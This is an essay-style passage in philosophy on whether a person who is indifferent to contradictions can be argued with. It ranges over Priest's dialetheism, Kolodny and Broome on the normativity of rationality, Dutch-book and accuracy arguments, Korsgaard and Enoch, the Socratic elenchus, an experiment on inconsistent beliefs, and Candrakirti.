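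Priest's other evidence comes from the disjunctive syllogism, which infers C from "A or C" and "not A". In LP this step can lead from true premises to an untrue conclusion, but only when A is both true and false and C is not true. People use it constantly and it rarely misleads them, so either sentences that are both true and false are scarce or untrue sentences are. If untrue sentences were scarce, we would rarely reach a wrong conclusion about anything, but we often do. So sentences that are both true and false must be scarce.

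This argument seems good enough for ordinary subjects like dinners and promises, which supply most of the evidence. It is less useful for sentences that refer to themselves. The disjunctive syllogism has no such record there, and a dialetheist expects contradictions among these sentences, so a low average rate of contradictions is weak evidence about them. But Priest does not need the argument to work there, because he thinks other considerations outweigh the improbability of a contradiction in those cases.

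People choose between theories of any kind by considering such things as simplicity, the ability to solve problems, and freedom from excuses invented to save the theory. Consistency also counts, but it is not enough by itself, as Priest shows with a well-prepared believer in a flat earth. When told that people have sailed round the world, the believer says that they went in a circle on a flat surface. When shown photographs from space, he says that light bends up there, or that the CIA faked them. His position may be consistent, but he is still irrational. Priest admits that he has no general test for which contradictions to accept, and says that nobody has one for other kinds of belief either.

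An improbable contradiction still counts as evidence against a position. Suppose, as before, that the promise and the principle about promises are each 95% likely, but that Nora is a dialetheist who allows a 1% chance that all three of her claims are true. The expected number of true claims is then at most 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.99, or 2.01, instead of 2. That raises the maximum probability of "I need not go" from 10% to 11%. Tom can't prove to her that one of her claims is untrue, but he can show that she is very probably wrong to think she may stay at home.

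The dialetheist therefore isn't an indifferent agent. When she discovers a contradiction in her views, she has a reason to ask why she holds them and look for a better alternative, whereas an indifferent agent wouldn't start looking. Priest calls inconsistency a "rational black mark". Unlike other people, the dialetheist thinks she will occasionally find nothing better than the contradiction.

### Rejection and the word "not"

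None of this helps Tom unless the dialetheist can give something up and tell him so. Suppose he says that Nora promised, and she replies, "I did not promise." Most people who said this would be disagreeing with him, but a dialetheist might not be, because she could believe both that she promised and that she did not. Philosophers call this the exclusion problem. If "not A" doesn't exclude A, a dialetheist seems unable to say that someone else is wrong.

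Priest replies that denying a claim and asserting its negation are different acts. To deny a claim is to express that one rejects it, which means dropping it from one's beliefs or refusing to adopt it. Even people with ordinary views about logic sometimes assert a claim's negation without denying the claim. For example, someone under questioning says one thing and, ten minutes later, says something that amounts to its negation. She has contradicted herself because she has not withdrawn the first claim. A speaker can also deny a claim without using a negation, by thumping the table or by tone of voice. Listeners have to work out from the context which act the speaker is performing, as they already do with "The door is open", which can be a statement, a question or an order to close it.

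So Nora can accept both a claim and its negation, but she can't both accept and reject the same claim. If Tom can show that her views lead to something she rejects, she has to either change her views or stop rejecting it. What she rejects can be perfectly consistent, like Priest's example of the claim that he is a fried egg, which is much harder to believe than that the Liar is both true and false. Reductio in the looser sense, where the absurdity is only a ridiculous falsehood, therefore works about as well on a dialetheist as on anyone else.

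In *Can Contradictions Be True?*, Smiley and Priest (1993) debated the more basic objection that the dialetheist's "not" is not really negation. Quine had similarly complained that someone who changes the logic has only changed the subject. Priest answers that two physicists with different theories of motion are still both talking about motion. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a critic can say that the main purpose of "not" is to exclude the original claim, and that a word which fails to do this has a weak claim to be called negation.

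The appeal to rejection also has a drawback, because rejecting is something a person does and not part of what a sentence means. Tom can say, "If Nora did not promise, the host has no right to complain." A dialetheist who wants the if-clause to exclude Nora's having promised can't do this by rejecting the claim that she promised, because an act of rejection can't be part of an if-clause. She can reject a claim outright, but it is harder for her to reason about what would follow if someone else were right to reject it.

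Rejection also leads to puzzles. Brouwer, in *A Paradox of Rejection*, constructs a proposition about the attitude of rejection itself. Anyone who has an opinion about it ends up with a rationally unacceptable set of attitudes, and anyone who has no opinion falls short in some other way. Priest considers a similar claim, "I deny this claim". Anyone who denies it makes it obviously true and so should not have denied it, while anyone who doesn't deny it makes it obviously false and so apparently should have. He suggests that one may have to accept failing an obligation here. He also points out that a classical logician faces the same difficulty, so it gives little reason to prefer classical logic.

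### Lewis's refusal to debate

The philosopher David Lewis thought that arguing about the law of non-contradiction was pointless. In 1982 he wrote that no truth could have a true negation, that this was certain, and that he would not defend it. He admitted that this was dogmatic and against the rules of debate, but said that Priest and his ally Richard Routley had questioned so much that he had no undisputed premises left to argue from. In 1999 Beall and Priest invited him to write for their collection. He declined in a letter, which was published there after his death. He explained that a debate needs common ground, which cannot include the principles in dispute. He thought the law was so much more certain than everything else that a successful defence based on anything else would hardly matter.

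Otávio Bueno and Mark Colyvan, in the same volume, answer that the two sides share more than Lewis allowed. Both agree that not everything is true, so both agree that one can't combine true contradictions with explosion. They disagree about which to give up. They also agree about how the Liar leads to a contradiction, and that every way of avoiding it has drawbacks. Bueno and Colyvan think that several less certain considerations can together outweigh a more certain one. They add that "not everything is true" seems more certain than the law of non-contradiction, since both sides take it for granted.

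This shows that a debate is possible, and the collection is an example of one, but it doesn't show that Lewis was irrational to stay out of it. If he was as sure of the law as he said, an argument for it could not have made him much surer, and an argument against it would mainly have given him a reason to look for the false premise.

Lewis made a better point in a second letter to Priest, written in 2001. By then he was convinced that he could reason about impossible situations, at least subtly impossible ones, but in doing so he would reject any supposition that led to a blatant impossibility. He could understand giving up reductio entirely, but not using it only sometimes. Priest would presumably reply that one uses it when the contradiction is less believable than the assumptions that led to it. That is reasonable advice, but it leaves each case to judgement. Tom and a dialetheist might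 agree on every step of a derivation and still disagree about whether to accept the contradiction or reject an assumption.

### Accepting everything

Argument is least useful against a trivialist, who believes that everything is true, including that the moon is made of cheese, that it isn't, and that trivialism is false. Hardly anyone has seriously defended this view, and dialetheists reject it as firmly as other people do.

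The trivialist already accepts anything Tom can prove. If he derives a contradiction from her beliefs, she agrees with it, and she also agrees that it refutes her. A valid argument can't expose a flaw in her view either, because valid arguments never lead from truths to something untrue, and if everything were true, there would be nothing untrue to reach. Beall points out that even classical logic, on an intuitive understanding of validity, allows a trivial world in which every sentence is true. LP allows one explicitly. In LP, if every basic sentence is both true and false, so is every sentence built from them with "not", "and" and "or".

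Trivialism, the view that everything is true, is meaningful but wrong. Tom might dismiss it as meaningless because it rules nothing out, but Priest disagrees. The negation of "everything is true" is "something is not true", which is clearly meaningful and correct, and a meaningful sentence can hardly have a meaningless negation.

Evidence against trivialism is also easy to find. Bueno and Colyvan suggest looking at the earth, which is not completely covered with water. That gives anyone who is not a trivialist a good reason to reject trivialism. The trivialist will agree that the earth is not completely covered with water, and will say that it is completely covered as well. Tom can refute her position and defeat her in front of almost any audience, but he can't persuade her to give anything up. She would happily say that she had, because she accepts every sentence, including "I reject trivialism".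 To actually reject trivialism, she would have to stop believing something.

Aristotle's refutation works better against her than against the dialetheist. Someone who agrees to everything tells her listeners nothing about what she thinks, so a conversation with her is about nothing, as he said of the man who answers "yes and no". He would also have looked at what she did. If she calls a taxi and gives the driver the host's address, she has chosen that address over every other in the city. She might say she is only acting as if she believed the dinner was there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that she would have to explain how an as-if belief differs from a belief, and that an as-if belief may commit her to the law of non-contradiction just as much. She would accept that too, but she would still have to choose one address to get to the dinner.

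## Does an agent that does not care about consistency have a reason to be consistent?

Unlike dialetheists and trivialists, an indifferent agent need not have unusual views about contradictions. Nora may accept all of classical logic. She agrees with Tom that her three claims about the dinner cannot all be true, then asks why she should do anything about it. Tom says that doing nothing would be irrational. She agrees again and asks what reason she has to be rational.

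### Requirements and reasons

Nora's question makes sense because a requirement is not the same as a reason. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, compares rationality with Catholicism, which requires people to abstain from meat on Fridays. An atheist can agree that eating steak on a Friday is incorrect by Catholic rules without thinking that she has any reason to order something else. Rationality is also a system of rules, which require people, for example, not to have contradictory beliefs and to intend whatever they think is necessary for their ends. Someone who breaks these rules is irrational by definition, but that doesn't settle whether she had any reason to follow them.

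One answer is that people always ought to do what rationality requires, because rationality requires it. A more cautious answer is that the requirement is always a reason to comply, but other reasons can outweigh it. If having contradictory beliefs would prevent a war, perhaps one ought to have them. Broome also considers a weaker claim, that there is always some reason to do what rationality requires, though that reason may be something other than the requirement.

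People can also go against a reason without being irrational. If the host serves Nora fish that contains salmonella, and she has no way of knowing, she has a strong reason not to eat it but isn't irrational if she does. According to *Practical reason*, such cases arise because a person's rationality depends only on her mind, while what she ought to do often depends on the world outside it. Some philosophers reply that only the reasons her evidence makes available to her should count.

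Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* distinguishes substantive rationality, which is responding well to one's reasons, from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. Nobody needs a further reason to do what her reasons support, so Nora's question is only about structural rationality.

### What exactly does rationality require?

The answer depends partly on how we state the requirement to be consistent. A natural version is "if you believe something, rationality requires you not to believe its negation". But suppose Nora believes, through wishful thinking, that a dinner is on Sunday, while the invitation in her hand says Saturday. If she ought to do what this rule requires, she ought not to believe that the dinner isn't on Sunday, even though her evidence shows that it isn't. *The Normativity of Rationality*, a survey of the debate, gives a similar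 example about intentions. A job applicant intends to get a job and believes she can get it only by assassinating her main rival. If rationality requires her to intend the means to her end, and she ought to do what rationality requires, then she ought to intend to kill him.

The usual solution is that rationality prohibits the combination without requiring any particular attitude. The applicant must not, at the same time, intend to get the job, believe that getting it requires a murder, and fail to intend the murder. She can comply by no longer trying to get the job.

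This solution has trouble with people who can't change their minds. The philosopher Kieran Setiya describes a smoker who intends to smoke, believes that he has to buy cigarettes to do so, and is psychologically unable to drop either attitude. He can be coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to take the only means to whatever he ought to achieve, then he ought to intend to buy them. Some philosophers reject this principle about means. Michael Bratman suggests instead that the reason to be coherent doesn't apply when a person can't change the relevant attitudes.

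### Kolodny's challenge

Niko Kolodny asked Nora's question in the title of a 2005 paper, "Why Be Rational?". He thinks that when we work out what to believe, all that matters is what our evidence makes likely to be true. If Nora wants to know whether she promised, she can look for the message she sent to the host. Once she has read it, knowing that believing it would also make her consistent doesn't help her decide. She could have become consistent by tossing a coin to decide which claim to drop, but that would not have brought her closer to the truth. Presenting Kolodny's argument in *Consistency, Obligations, and Accuracy-Dominance Vindications*, Daoust (2020) notes that a perfectly consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false. Kolodny finds it outlandish to count "psychic tidiness" alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge as something worth having for its own sake.

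Kolodny's argument doesn't mean that Nora can ignore Tom. Tom has proved that she is wrong about something, and if she cares about the truth, she has a reason to find out what. But that is a reason to look for a mistake, and her inconsistency matters only because it showed that there was one. The writer in the preface paradox already expects mistakes in his book, so a friend who points out the inconsistency tells him nothing new.

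Kolodny also tries to explain why consistency seems to matter in itself. He thinks rationality requires a person to have an attitude only when she believes she has conclusive reason to have it. So whenever rationality requires an attitude of her, it seems to her that she has conclusive reason to have it, even if she is mistaken. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note two difficulties. We also criticize other people as irrational, and we needn't share their beliefs about their reasons. And many inconsistent beliefs, such as Nora's three claims about promises and a dinner, don't seem to involve any belief about reasons.

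### Broome's search for a reason

Broome is inclined to think that we always have a reason to do what rationality requires, and Kolodny's arguments don't convince him otherwise. But he can't find a good argument for his own view and calls himself agnostic.

The most promising idea he considers is that being rational helps people to achieve what they ought to achieve. This is not always true. Suppose you believe you ought not to sell your car, but in fact you ought to. Rationality requires you to intend what you believe you ought to do, so if you are rational you will probably keep the car, and do worse than if you had been irrational.

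Perhaps people have reason to have a general ability to be rational, which Broome calls the rational faculty. He is willing to assume that it is part of the best means psychologically available to us for achieving much of what we ought to achieve, though he imagines a "quirky world" in which people who believe whatever comes into their heads do better. But even if we ought to have the faculty, it doesn't follow that we have a reason to do each thing it causes us to do. For example, a patient who ought to take a drug for a serious disease has no reason to be unsteady on her feet, even if she knows the drug will make her so.

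Being perfectly rational would include satisfying each requirement, but nobody can be perfectly rational, and the example of the car suggests that it would not be best even if we could. So saying that we ought to be perfectly rational doesn't help to show that we have a reason to satisfy each requirement.

Broome still leaves room for criticism. If we ought to have the rational faculty, we can be criticized for an inconsistency because it is evidence that we lack that faculty, or at least don't have it to the highest degree. On this view, Tom can fairly criticize Nora even if she has no reason to make these particular claims consistent. But one inconsistency about a dinner is weak evidence, and Nora could reply that she has been consistent about other dinners.

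Nadeem Hussain and Nicholas Southwood think Broome and Kolodny are looking for the wrong kind of answer. They draw on H. A. Prichard, who argued in 1912 that philosophers would never find reasons that could persuade an egoist to be moral, but that this didn't mean there were no reasons to be moral. Those reasons belong to morality, and an egoist can't appreciate them. The reasons to be consistent might belong to rationality in the same way. *The Normativity of Rationality* answers that we can at least say what some moral reasons are. For example, having promised a friend a postcard is a reason to send one. It is much less clear what the corresponding reason to be consistent is. And if an indifferent agent can't appreciate the reason, telling her about it is unlikely to change her mind.

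### Worsnip's reply

Kolodny doubts that anyone could use consistency as a reason when deciding what to believe, and this doubt is harder to answer. If someone offered Nora money to believe that the dinner is on Sunday, the money might make her wish she believed it, but it wouldn't help her work out the date. Consistency with her other beliefs seems no more helpful, since those beliefs may be wrong.

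Alex Worsnip answers that consistency matters at an earlier stage. As Daoust (2023) explains, Worsnip thinks we should treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits when we deliberate. On this view, Nora should first rule out keeping all three claims and then use the evidence to choose among the remaining combinations, rather than ask whether consistency supports "I promised to go" more than "I need not go". Worsnip's account describes fairly well what people do when they find a contradiction in their views and care about it.

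It is less clear that the proposal gives Nora a reason to start. If she asks why she should rule out keeping all three claims, Tom will say that they can't all be true. But that is a consideration about truth, which Kolodny can accept. The preface writer seems right not to rule out his own inconsistent beliefs, so the instruction can't apply to every inconsistent set. Daoust thinks the proposal leaves some important questions open, and Kiesewetter has also criticized it.

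Kiesewetter prefers to explain the irrationality of incoherent attitudes by saying that a person's reasons can never support all of them. If he is right, the fault in Nora's position is that she has ignored some reason. Critics of this view describe someone who may go to the supermarket or not, and whose evidence shows that she would have to get on her bike to go. Her reasons allow her to intend to go, and they also allow her not to intend to get on her bike, but the combination is incoherent. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* suggests that coherence may have no importance on its own and still matter as part of a larger account of justification and responding to evidence.

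### Losing money on the weather

Tom might do better to start from something Nora already wants. Say she is 60% sure that it will rain on Saturday and also 60% sure that it won't. Exactly one of these will happen, so the two figures should add up to 100%, but hers add up to 120%. Tom offers her two tickets, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. If she values each ticket at its prize multiplied by her confidence of winning, she will pay 0.60 for each, or 1.20 for both. Only one ticket will win, so she gets 1 back and loses 0.20 whether or not it rains.

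If she is only 40% sure of each, Tom can instead buy both tickets from her for 0.80 and collect 1.

The argument assumes that Nora cares about money, is willing to bet at these prices, and has someone to bet with. She could avoid the loss by never betting, but ordinary decisions sometimes work like bets. For example, if she is planning a picnic, she may spend too much on both sunshades and a tent.

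She could also keep her opinions and refuse to buy the second ticket. She can see that the two tickets together will pay exactly 1, so she should not give 1.20 for the pair, even though she still thinks each is worth 0.60. To protect her money, she has to notice when separate purchases add up to a guaranteed loss, and act on that rather than on her opinion of each one. She then needs some consistency in what she does, even if she never changes her mind about the weather.

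This gives Nora a reason to avoid guaranteed losses, but not always a reason to be consistent. If nobody offers her a bet, she may have no loss to avoid. And if someone paid her to be 60% sure that it will rain and 60% sure that it won't, her interest in money would give her a reason to stay inconsistent.

### Less accurate whatever happens

A related argument doesn't involve bets. We can measure how inaccurate Nora's confidence is by counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, squaring the difference between her confidence and that number for each claim, and adding the squares. If it rains, she is off by 0.4 on "it will rain" and by 0.6 on "it will not rain", so her total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it doesn't rain, the two errors swap and the total is the same. Someone who was 50% sure of each claim would have scored 0.50 in either case.

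| Confidence in rain | Confidence in no rain | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

So Nora can tell, without looking at a forecast, that she could be more accurate. The philosopher James M. Joyce argued in 1998 that the same is true of anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, and concluded that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey those laws.

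Daoust thinks the argument only gives Nora a reason not to be 60% sure of both, because she could do better in every case. It doesn't give her a reason to adopt just any consistent view. The view in the last row of the table is consistent, but if it rains it is far less accurate than her original view. Even 60% and 40% is less accurate than her original view if the day is dry. Daoust therefore distinguishes "one ought not to be inconsistent" from "one ought to be consistent". He thinks the second follows from the first only with a disputed assumption about how reasons against something relate to reasons for something else. On this view, one can accept Kolodny's point that consistency doesn't make beliefs true and still hold that something is wrong with Nora's.

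Daoust gives the same argument for plain belief, without percentages. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point, a false belief loses 2, and having no belief scores 0. Someone who believes both that it will rain and that it won't is certain to score −1, and would have scored 0 by believing neither. The penalty has to be larger than the reward, because if they were equal, believing both would also score 0. Daoust quotes Kevin Dorst's defence of the larger penalty. A person asked about a fair coin should believe neither that it will land heads nor that it will land tails, but if the reward were larger than the penalty, she would do better to believe both.

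The argument about percentages also depends on how one measures error. Adding up the distances without squaring them gives both Nora and the person who is 50% sure of each a total error of 1, so Nora no longer does worse. Plain distance has a serious drawback as a measure, since someone who is 60% sure of rain would expect to score better by becoming certain of it. Still, the argument gives Nora a reason to avoid these opinions, even if consistency means nothing to her, provided she cares about accuracy by a suitable measure. It gives her no reason to change them if she would rather have whichever opinions cheer her up.

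### Paying to end up where one began

Inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money. Nora prefers an armchair to a bicycle, a bicycle to a camera, and a camera to an armchair, and she would pay 1 to swap any of these for the one she prefers to it. She owns the armchair. Tom offers her the camera for the armchair and 1, then the bicycle for the camera and 1, then the armchair for the bicycle and 1. She accepts each offer, so she ends up with her armchair again and is 3 poorer.

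If she sees what Tom is doing, she can stop after the first swap and keep the camera. But then she has to turn down a bicycle that she prefers to the camera enough to pay for the swap. As with the tickets, she can avoid the loss only by acting on her view of the whole series instead of her view of a single trade.

Nora may answer that she got what she wanted each time. Tom can show her that the series was a mistake only if she also prefers having the armchair and her 3 to having the armchair alone. That seems safe to assume about most people, but it is still an assumption about her aims, and it requires them to be fairly orderly. If her preferences about money were also circular, so that she liked 3 more than 2, 2 more than 1, 1 more than nothing, and nothing more than 3, she would have no settled view about whether she had lost anything.

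The other two arguments similarly depend on what Nora wants. Losing 0.20 is a problem for her only if she doesn't also welcome the loss, and the accuracy score gives her a reason to change only if she wants a lower one. So each argument relies on a coherent part of her outlook to challenge an incoherent part. Tom would have no basis for arguing with an agent whose outlook had no coherent part.

### Could such an agent have beliefs?

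Donald Davidson argued that such an agent couldn't have beliefs. We work out what someone believes from what she says and does, and we can do this only if most of it fits together. If Nora believes dinner is at eight, we expect her to think it is in the evening, call a taxi around half past seven, and be surprised if the host has already gone to bed. She might not do one or two of these things. But if she did none of them, and nothing else she said or did depended on when dinner was, we would have no basis for saying she believed it was at eight rather than at noon.

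Davidson accepted that people are sometimes irrational. His example is Carlos, who believes both that he will fail his driving test and that he will pass it. We can understand Carlos because he has many ordinary beliefs about cars, examiners and his earlier failures.

One might object that Davidson's argument shows only what other people could discover, and that a thoroughly incoherent creature might have beliefs nobody can identify. Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could find out everything there is to a person's beliefs, but someone who rejects this view can resist his conclusion. His argument therefore assumes more than Aristotle's, which requires only that the opponent say something with a definite meaning.

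In *What is (In)coherence?*, Worsnip proposes that when attitudes are incoherent, anyone who holds them together is disposed to give up at least one when they are fully transparent to her, and that this disposition is part of what makes them the attitudes they are. Carlos fits this account if he can believe both things only because he doesn't consider them together. Nora might fit it too, if she has the disposition but something else, such as stubbornness, gets in the way. A dialetheist is a harder case, because she considers the Liar and its negation together and intends to keep believing both. Worsnip could say that these two beliefs are not incoherent, or that she has the disposition but has learned to resist it, but neither answer is obviously right.

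Arguments of this kind can also prove too much. Some philosophers think that nobody can believe an outright contradiction. If so, a rule against believing one prohibits nothing, at least if a genuine requirement must be one that people can break. To support a norm of consistency, the argument must show that belief requires some coherence but that people can still sometimes be inconsistent.

### Korsgaard and the shmagent

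Christine Korsgaard makes an argument about action that resembles Davidson's about belief. She thinks an action is something a person does as a whole, not a movement that one of her impulses produces, and that a person makes herself into a single agent by governing herself with principles. Suppose Nora's wish to go makes her put on her coat, her wish to stay makes her take it off, and this goes on all evening. It is hard to say that she has decided anything. To act, she has to settle on going or staying. Korsgaard concludes that the norms of practical reason have authority over us because we couldn't act without them.

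A simple version of this argument fails because people often break these norms and are still agents. Someone who intends to catch a train but never gets round to buying a ticket is still an agent. Korsgaard's defenders can say that an agent needs only a general disposition to be coherent. *The Normativity of Rationality* gives two replies. Kolodny doubts that even the disposition is necessary, and if it is, that doesn't explain why anyone should avoid incoherence on every occasion. Broome's argument about the rational faculty had the same problem.

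David Enoch raised a different objection in 2006. He grants, for the sake of argument, Korsgaard's claim that nothing counts as an agent unless it governs itself by certain norms. He then imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but doesn't care about meeting the conditions for being one. When told that it isn't really acting, the shmagent replies that it is happy to do something similar instead. The rules of chess determine how a player may move a bishop, but they don't give someone who would rather play a slightly different game a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks we would likewise need a reason to be agents, and that the nature of agency can't provide one.

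Many defenders of Korsgaard's approach reply that people can choose not to play chess but can't choose not to be agents. Even the shmagent seems to be doing what agents do when she asks for a reason. This is a good reply to a person who thinks she has opted out, but being unable to leave a chess game doesn't give someone a reason to try to win it. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where the norm's authority comes from, and that philosophers have greatly overestimated the force of Enoch's objection. Another reply is that agents can have reasons because of what they are, even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

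Enoch's objection is strongest when someone uses the nature of agency to justify consistency to Nora. It is much weaker against the claim that something with no coherence at all could not have beliefs or aims. A shmagent may be content to have states that merely resemble beliefs, but it would still have to explain what makes one of them about the dinner and not about the moon. If its explanation is how that state fits with its other states and its actions, then it has some coherence.

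### Local and total indifference

An agent is locally indifferent if it does not care about one contradiction, or about contradictions on one subject, but still responds to the rest. It is totally indifferent if no contradiction in its position puts any pressure on it to change. Whitman's lines are compatible with either, but his indifference was probably local. He presumably stopped expecting a visitor when he heard that the visitor wasn't coming.

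The arguments from Davidson and Korsgaard cast doubt on total indifference but not on local indifference. Nora can be as coherent as belief and action require and still refuse to think about her promise. She also doesn't need to admire consistency, or have any opinion about it, to avoid total indifference. If she learns that the dinner has moved to nine and stops believing that it is at eight, she has changed her mind because she discovered a conflict. An agent can be coherent in this way out of habit and be sincerely puzzled when Tom calls coherence a norm.

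For the same reason, Tom can't conclude much from the fact that Nora responds to some contradictions. He still has to find out whether she will respond to this one, and she may do so only if it is connected to something else she wants. Suppose Tom has promised to drive her to the airport on Monday. Nora then has a use for the principle that every promise must be kept. She may be willing to apply it to Tom and not to herself, but if she wants to catch her plane, she has a reason to care whether he will tolerate that.

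## Can someone who ignores a contradiction lose the argument?

Suppose nothing Nora wants depends on her principle about promises, and she shrugs when Tom points out the conflict. The host has been listening and has to decide whether to keep a place for her at the table. Tom can now win without changing Nora's mind, as long as the host agrees that she has lost or there is a rule under which she has. But Socrates, who was famous for refuting people, didn't want to win this way and asked them to say only what they believed.

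### How Socrates refuted people

In Plato's early dialogues Socrates refutes people by asking them questions. Scholars call his method the elenchus, and most discussions of it start from a 1983 paper by the classicist Gregory Vlastos. Citizendium's *Elenchus* illustrates Vlastos's account with a definition of courage:

1. Someone asserts a thesis that Socrates considers false, such as "courage is endurance of the soul".
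2. Socrates gets him to agree to some further claims, in this case that courage is a fine thing and that ignorant endurance is not.
3. Socrates argues, and the other person agrees, that these claims imply that courage is not endurance of the soul. If it were, ignorant endurance would be courage and therefore a fine thing.
4. Socrates concludes that the thesis is false.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that Socrates usually doesn't argue for the claims in step 2. He only needs the other person to accept them, but they have to do so sincerely. Haslanger, in *Socratic Definition and the Elenchus*, follows Vlastos in calling this the "say what you believe" requirement. When Protagoras offers to grant a claim for the sake of discussion, Socrates angrily refuses, saying he wants to refute "you and me" and not an "if".

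Donald Davidson found it surprising that Socrates requires people to say what they believe, since one can show that a set of propositions is inconsistent whether or not anybody believes them, as he observes in *Plato's Philosopher*. The requirement makes more sense if Socrates is also examining the person. On Haslanger's summary, he wants to find out both how one ought to live and whether the person answering lives that way. An answer that somebody gives only to be agreeable doesn't help with that.

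### Vlastos's problem

Step 4 doesn't follow from the other three. Euthyphro defines the pious as whatever pleases all the gods, then accepts other claims that contradict this, and Socrates rejects the definition. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation* calls this inference "obviously wrong" as a matter of logic. Euthyphro could have kept his definition and taken back one of his other answers, just as Nora could give up any of her three claims. Vlastos called this the problem of the Socratic elenchus.

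Vlastos thought Socrates assumed, without saying so, that anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that imply its negation. If so, nobody's moral beliefs can be both consistent and partly false. Socrates had tested his own beliefs in argument for years without anyone finding a conflict in them, so he could infer that they were true. This would fill the gap, but the assumption is large, and Socrates never argues for it. Davidson thinks the method leads at best to consistency. He adds that if some of our beliefs are false and we don't know which, making them consistent may reduce our knowledge as easily as increase it.

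According to *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), Hugh Benson instead thinks that Socrates is trying to refute the other person's claim to have ethical knowledge, and that exposing an inconsistency is enough for this. Euthyphro says he is an expert on piety, and he is so sure of it that he is prosecuting his own father. If his answers about piety contradict each other, he isn't the expert he says he is, whichever answer is wrong. Inconsistency can't always refute a claim to knowledge, because the author in the preface paradox may know most of what is in his book even though his beliefs are inconsistent. But Euthyphro gave only a few answers, all about the one thing he claimed to understand.

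Benson's version also works on someone who doesn't mind contradicting himself. Euthyphro can ignore the contradiction, and at the end of the dialogue he hurries off to another appointment, but anyone who overheard the conversation still has a good reason not to ask him about piety.

### Answering without conviction

Two of Socrates' opponents evade the sincerity requirement. One is Callicles, who maintains in Plato's *Gorgias* that the strong should have more than the weak. When the argument goes against him, he starts agreeing with whatever Socrates says because, he says, "in that way I shall soonest bring the argument to an end". For a while he refuses to answer at all, and Socrates has to supply both the questions and the answers. Later, Socrates again asks him to keep saying what he thinks.

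In the first book of the *Republic*, Thrasymachus claims that justice is the advantage of the stronger. He asks what difference it makes to Socrates whether he believes this, and tells him to refute the argument instead. Surprisingly, Socrates says it makes no difference. Thrasymachus later says he will nod along as people do to old women telling stories. Socrates asks him not to answer against his own opinion, but Thrasymachus does it anyway.

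Their tactic prevents Socrates from examining what Callicles and Thrasymachus believe. He can show that their answers conflict, but he can't claim that their beliefs do, and he hasn't persuaded them. They still lose the argument, because both made their claims in front of an audience and then visibly ran out of replies. Socrates says he saw Thrasymachus blush.

But this kind of defeat may not last. At the start of the second book, Glaucon complains that Thrasymachus gave up too soon. He and his brother Adeimantus then restate the case against justice more carefully, though neither believes it, and Socrates spends most of the remaining nine books answering them. An audience that sees a speaker stop trying may reasonably wonder whether someone else could have defended the position better.

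### Contradictions people haven't noticed

Callicles knew that he was in trouble. Most people with inconsistent beliefs probably don't. Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, tested this with 500 adults in the United States, each of whom answered three related questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Someone who answers "no", "yes" and "yes" has contradicted herself. (Whales do have a little hair.)

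Some participants answered the questions in that order, so they gave an opinion about whales before anything reminded them of the rule about mammals. Others answered in the reverse order. Across four such sets of questions, 20.5% of the first group gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% of the second. The experimenters counted anyone who answered "I don't know" to any question as consistent, so these figures may be too low.

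The experimenters then showed each person their three answers together and asked whether they wanted to change any. In the fitted statistical model, the odds of changing an answer were about seven times as high for people whose answers conflicted. Of the 83 people who made a change, 70% changed an answer that was responsible for a conflict.

The participants may simply have understood a question differently the second time. To check this, Sommer and Lombrozo gave 274 other people both a set like the one about whales and a set that invites misunderstanding. For example, many people say that all ducks lay eggs, that male ducks don't, and that male ducks are ducks, probably because they take the first question to be about kinds of duck. These participants also explained why they had changed or kept their answers.

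| | Questions like the one about whales | Questions like the one about ducks |
|---|---|---|
| Gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of these, blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of these, blamed their reading of the question | 56% | 87% |

More than half of the people who contradicted themselves on the whale-type questions thought their answers could all be right on some reading. Only 8% of all participants gave inconsistent answers, wanted to revise them and blamed the answers themselves. Sommer and Lombrozo treat that figure as a very cautious estimate of how many held inconsistent beliefs.

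They conclude that people follow a norm of consistency and break it mainly when the relevant beliefs don't come to mind together. The first experiment supports the claim about memory well, since only the order of the questions differed. The evidence for the norm is weaker because, by Kolodny's reasoning, a participant who cared only about getting the answers right would also have wanted to change an answer, and the experiments can't separate the two motives. Participants also lost nothing by changing their minds about whales, whereas Callicles would have had to admit publicly that he had been wrong about how to live.

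The results do suggest why the elenchus often works. Socrates asks for the relevant beliefs one at a time, then puts them side by side, as the experimenters did when they showed people their answers. That can persuade someone who hasn't noticed a conflict between their beliefs, but not someone who has noticed it and doesn't care.

### Candrakīrti on the opponent who won't give way

The seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Candrakīrti considered an opponent who ignores a contradiction in the *Prasannapadā*, his commentary on Nāgārjuna. Nāgārjuna had denied that anything arises from itself, from something else, from both or from no cause. The Sāṃkhya school held that an effect already exists in its cause, and so things do arise from themselves. Buddhapālita, an earlier commentator, answered them with a reductio. In MacDonald's translation, *In Clear Words* (2015), Buddhapālita argues that it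 would be pointless for something that already exists to arise, and that if it could still arise, it would never stop arising.

Another commentator, Bhāviveka, objected that Buddhapālita had stated no formal reason or example and had left the Sāṃkhyas' objections unanswered. He also thought the argument undermined Nāgārjuna's position. If things don't arise from themselves because that would be pointless and endless, it seems to follow that they arise from something else, which Nāgārjuna had also denied.

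Candrakīrti replied that the reductio was complete. The Sāṃkhya says that an existing thing causes itself to arise. This implies that things arise again once they have arisen, and that their arising goes on for ever. The Sāṃkhya accepts neither, so his thesis contradicts his own views. Candrakīrti then asked what a formal proof could add, since a sensible opponent would already give up his thesis. He said that an opponent who kept it after being shown the contradiction would be shameless, and that the reason and example in a formal proof wouldn't move such a person either, adding that he did not argue with madmen.

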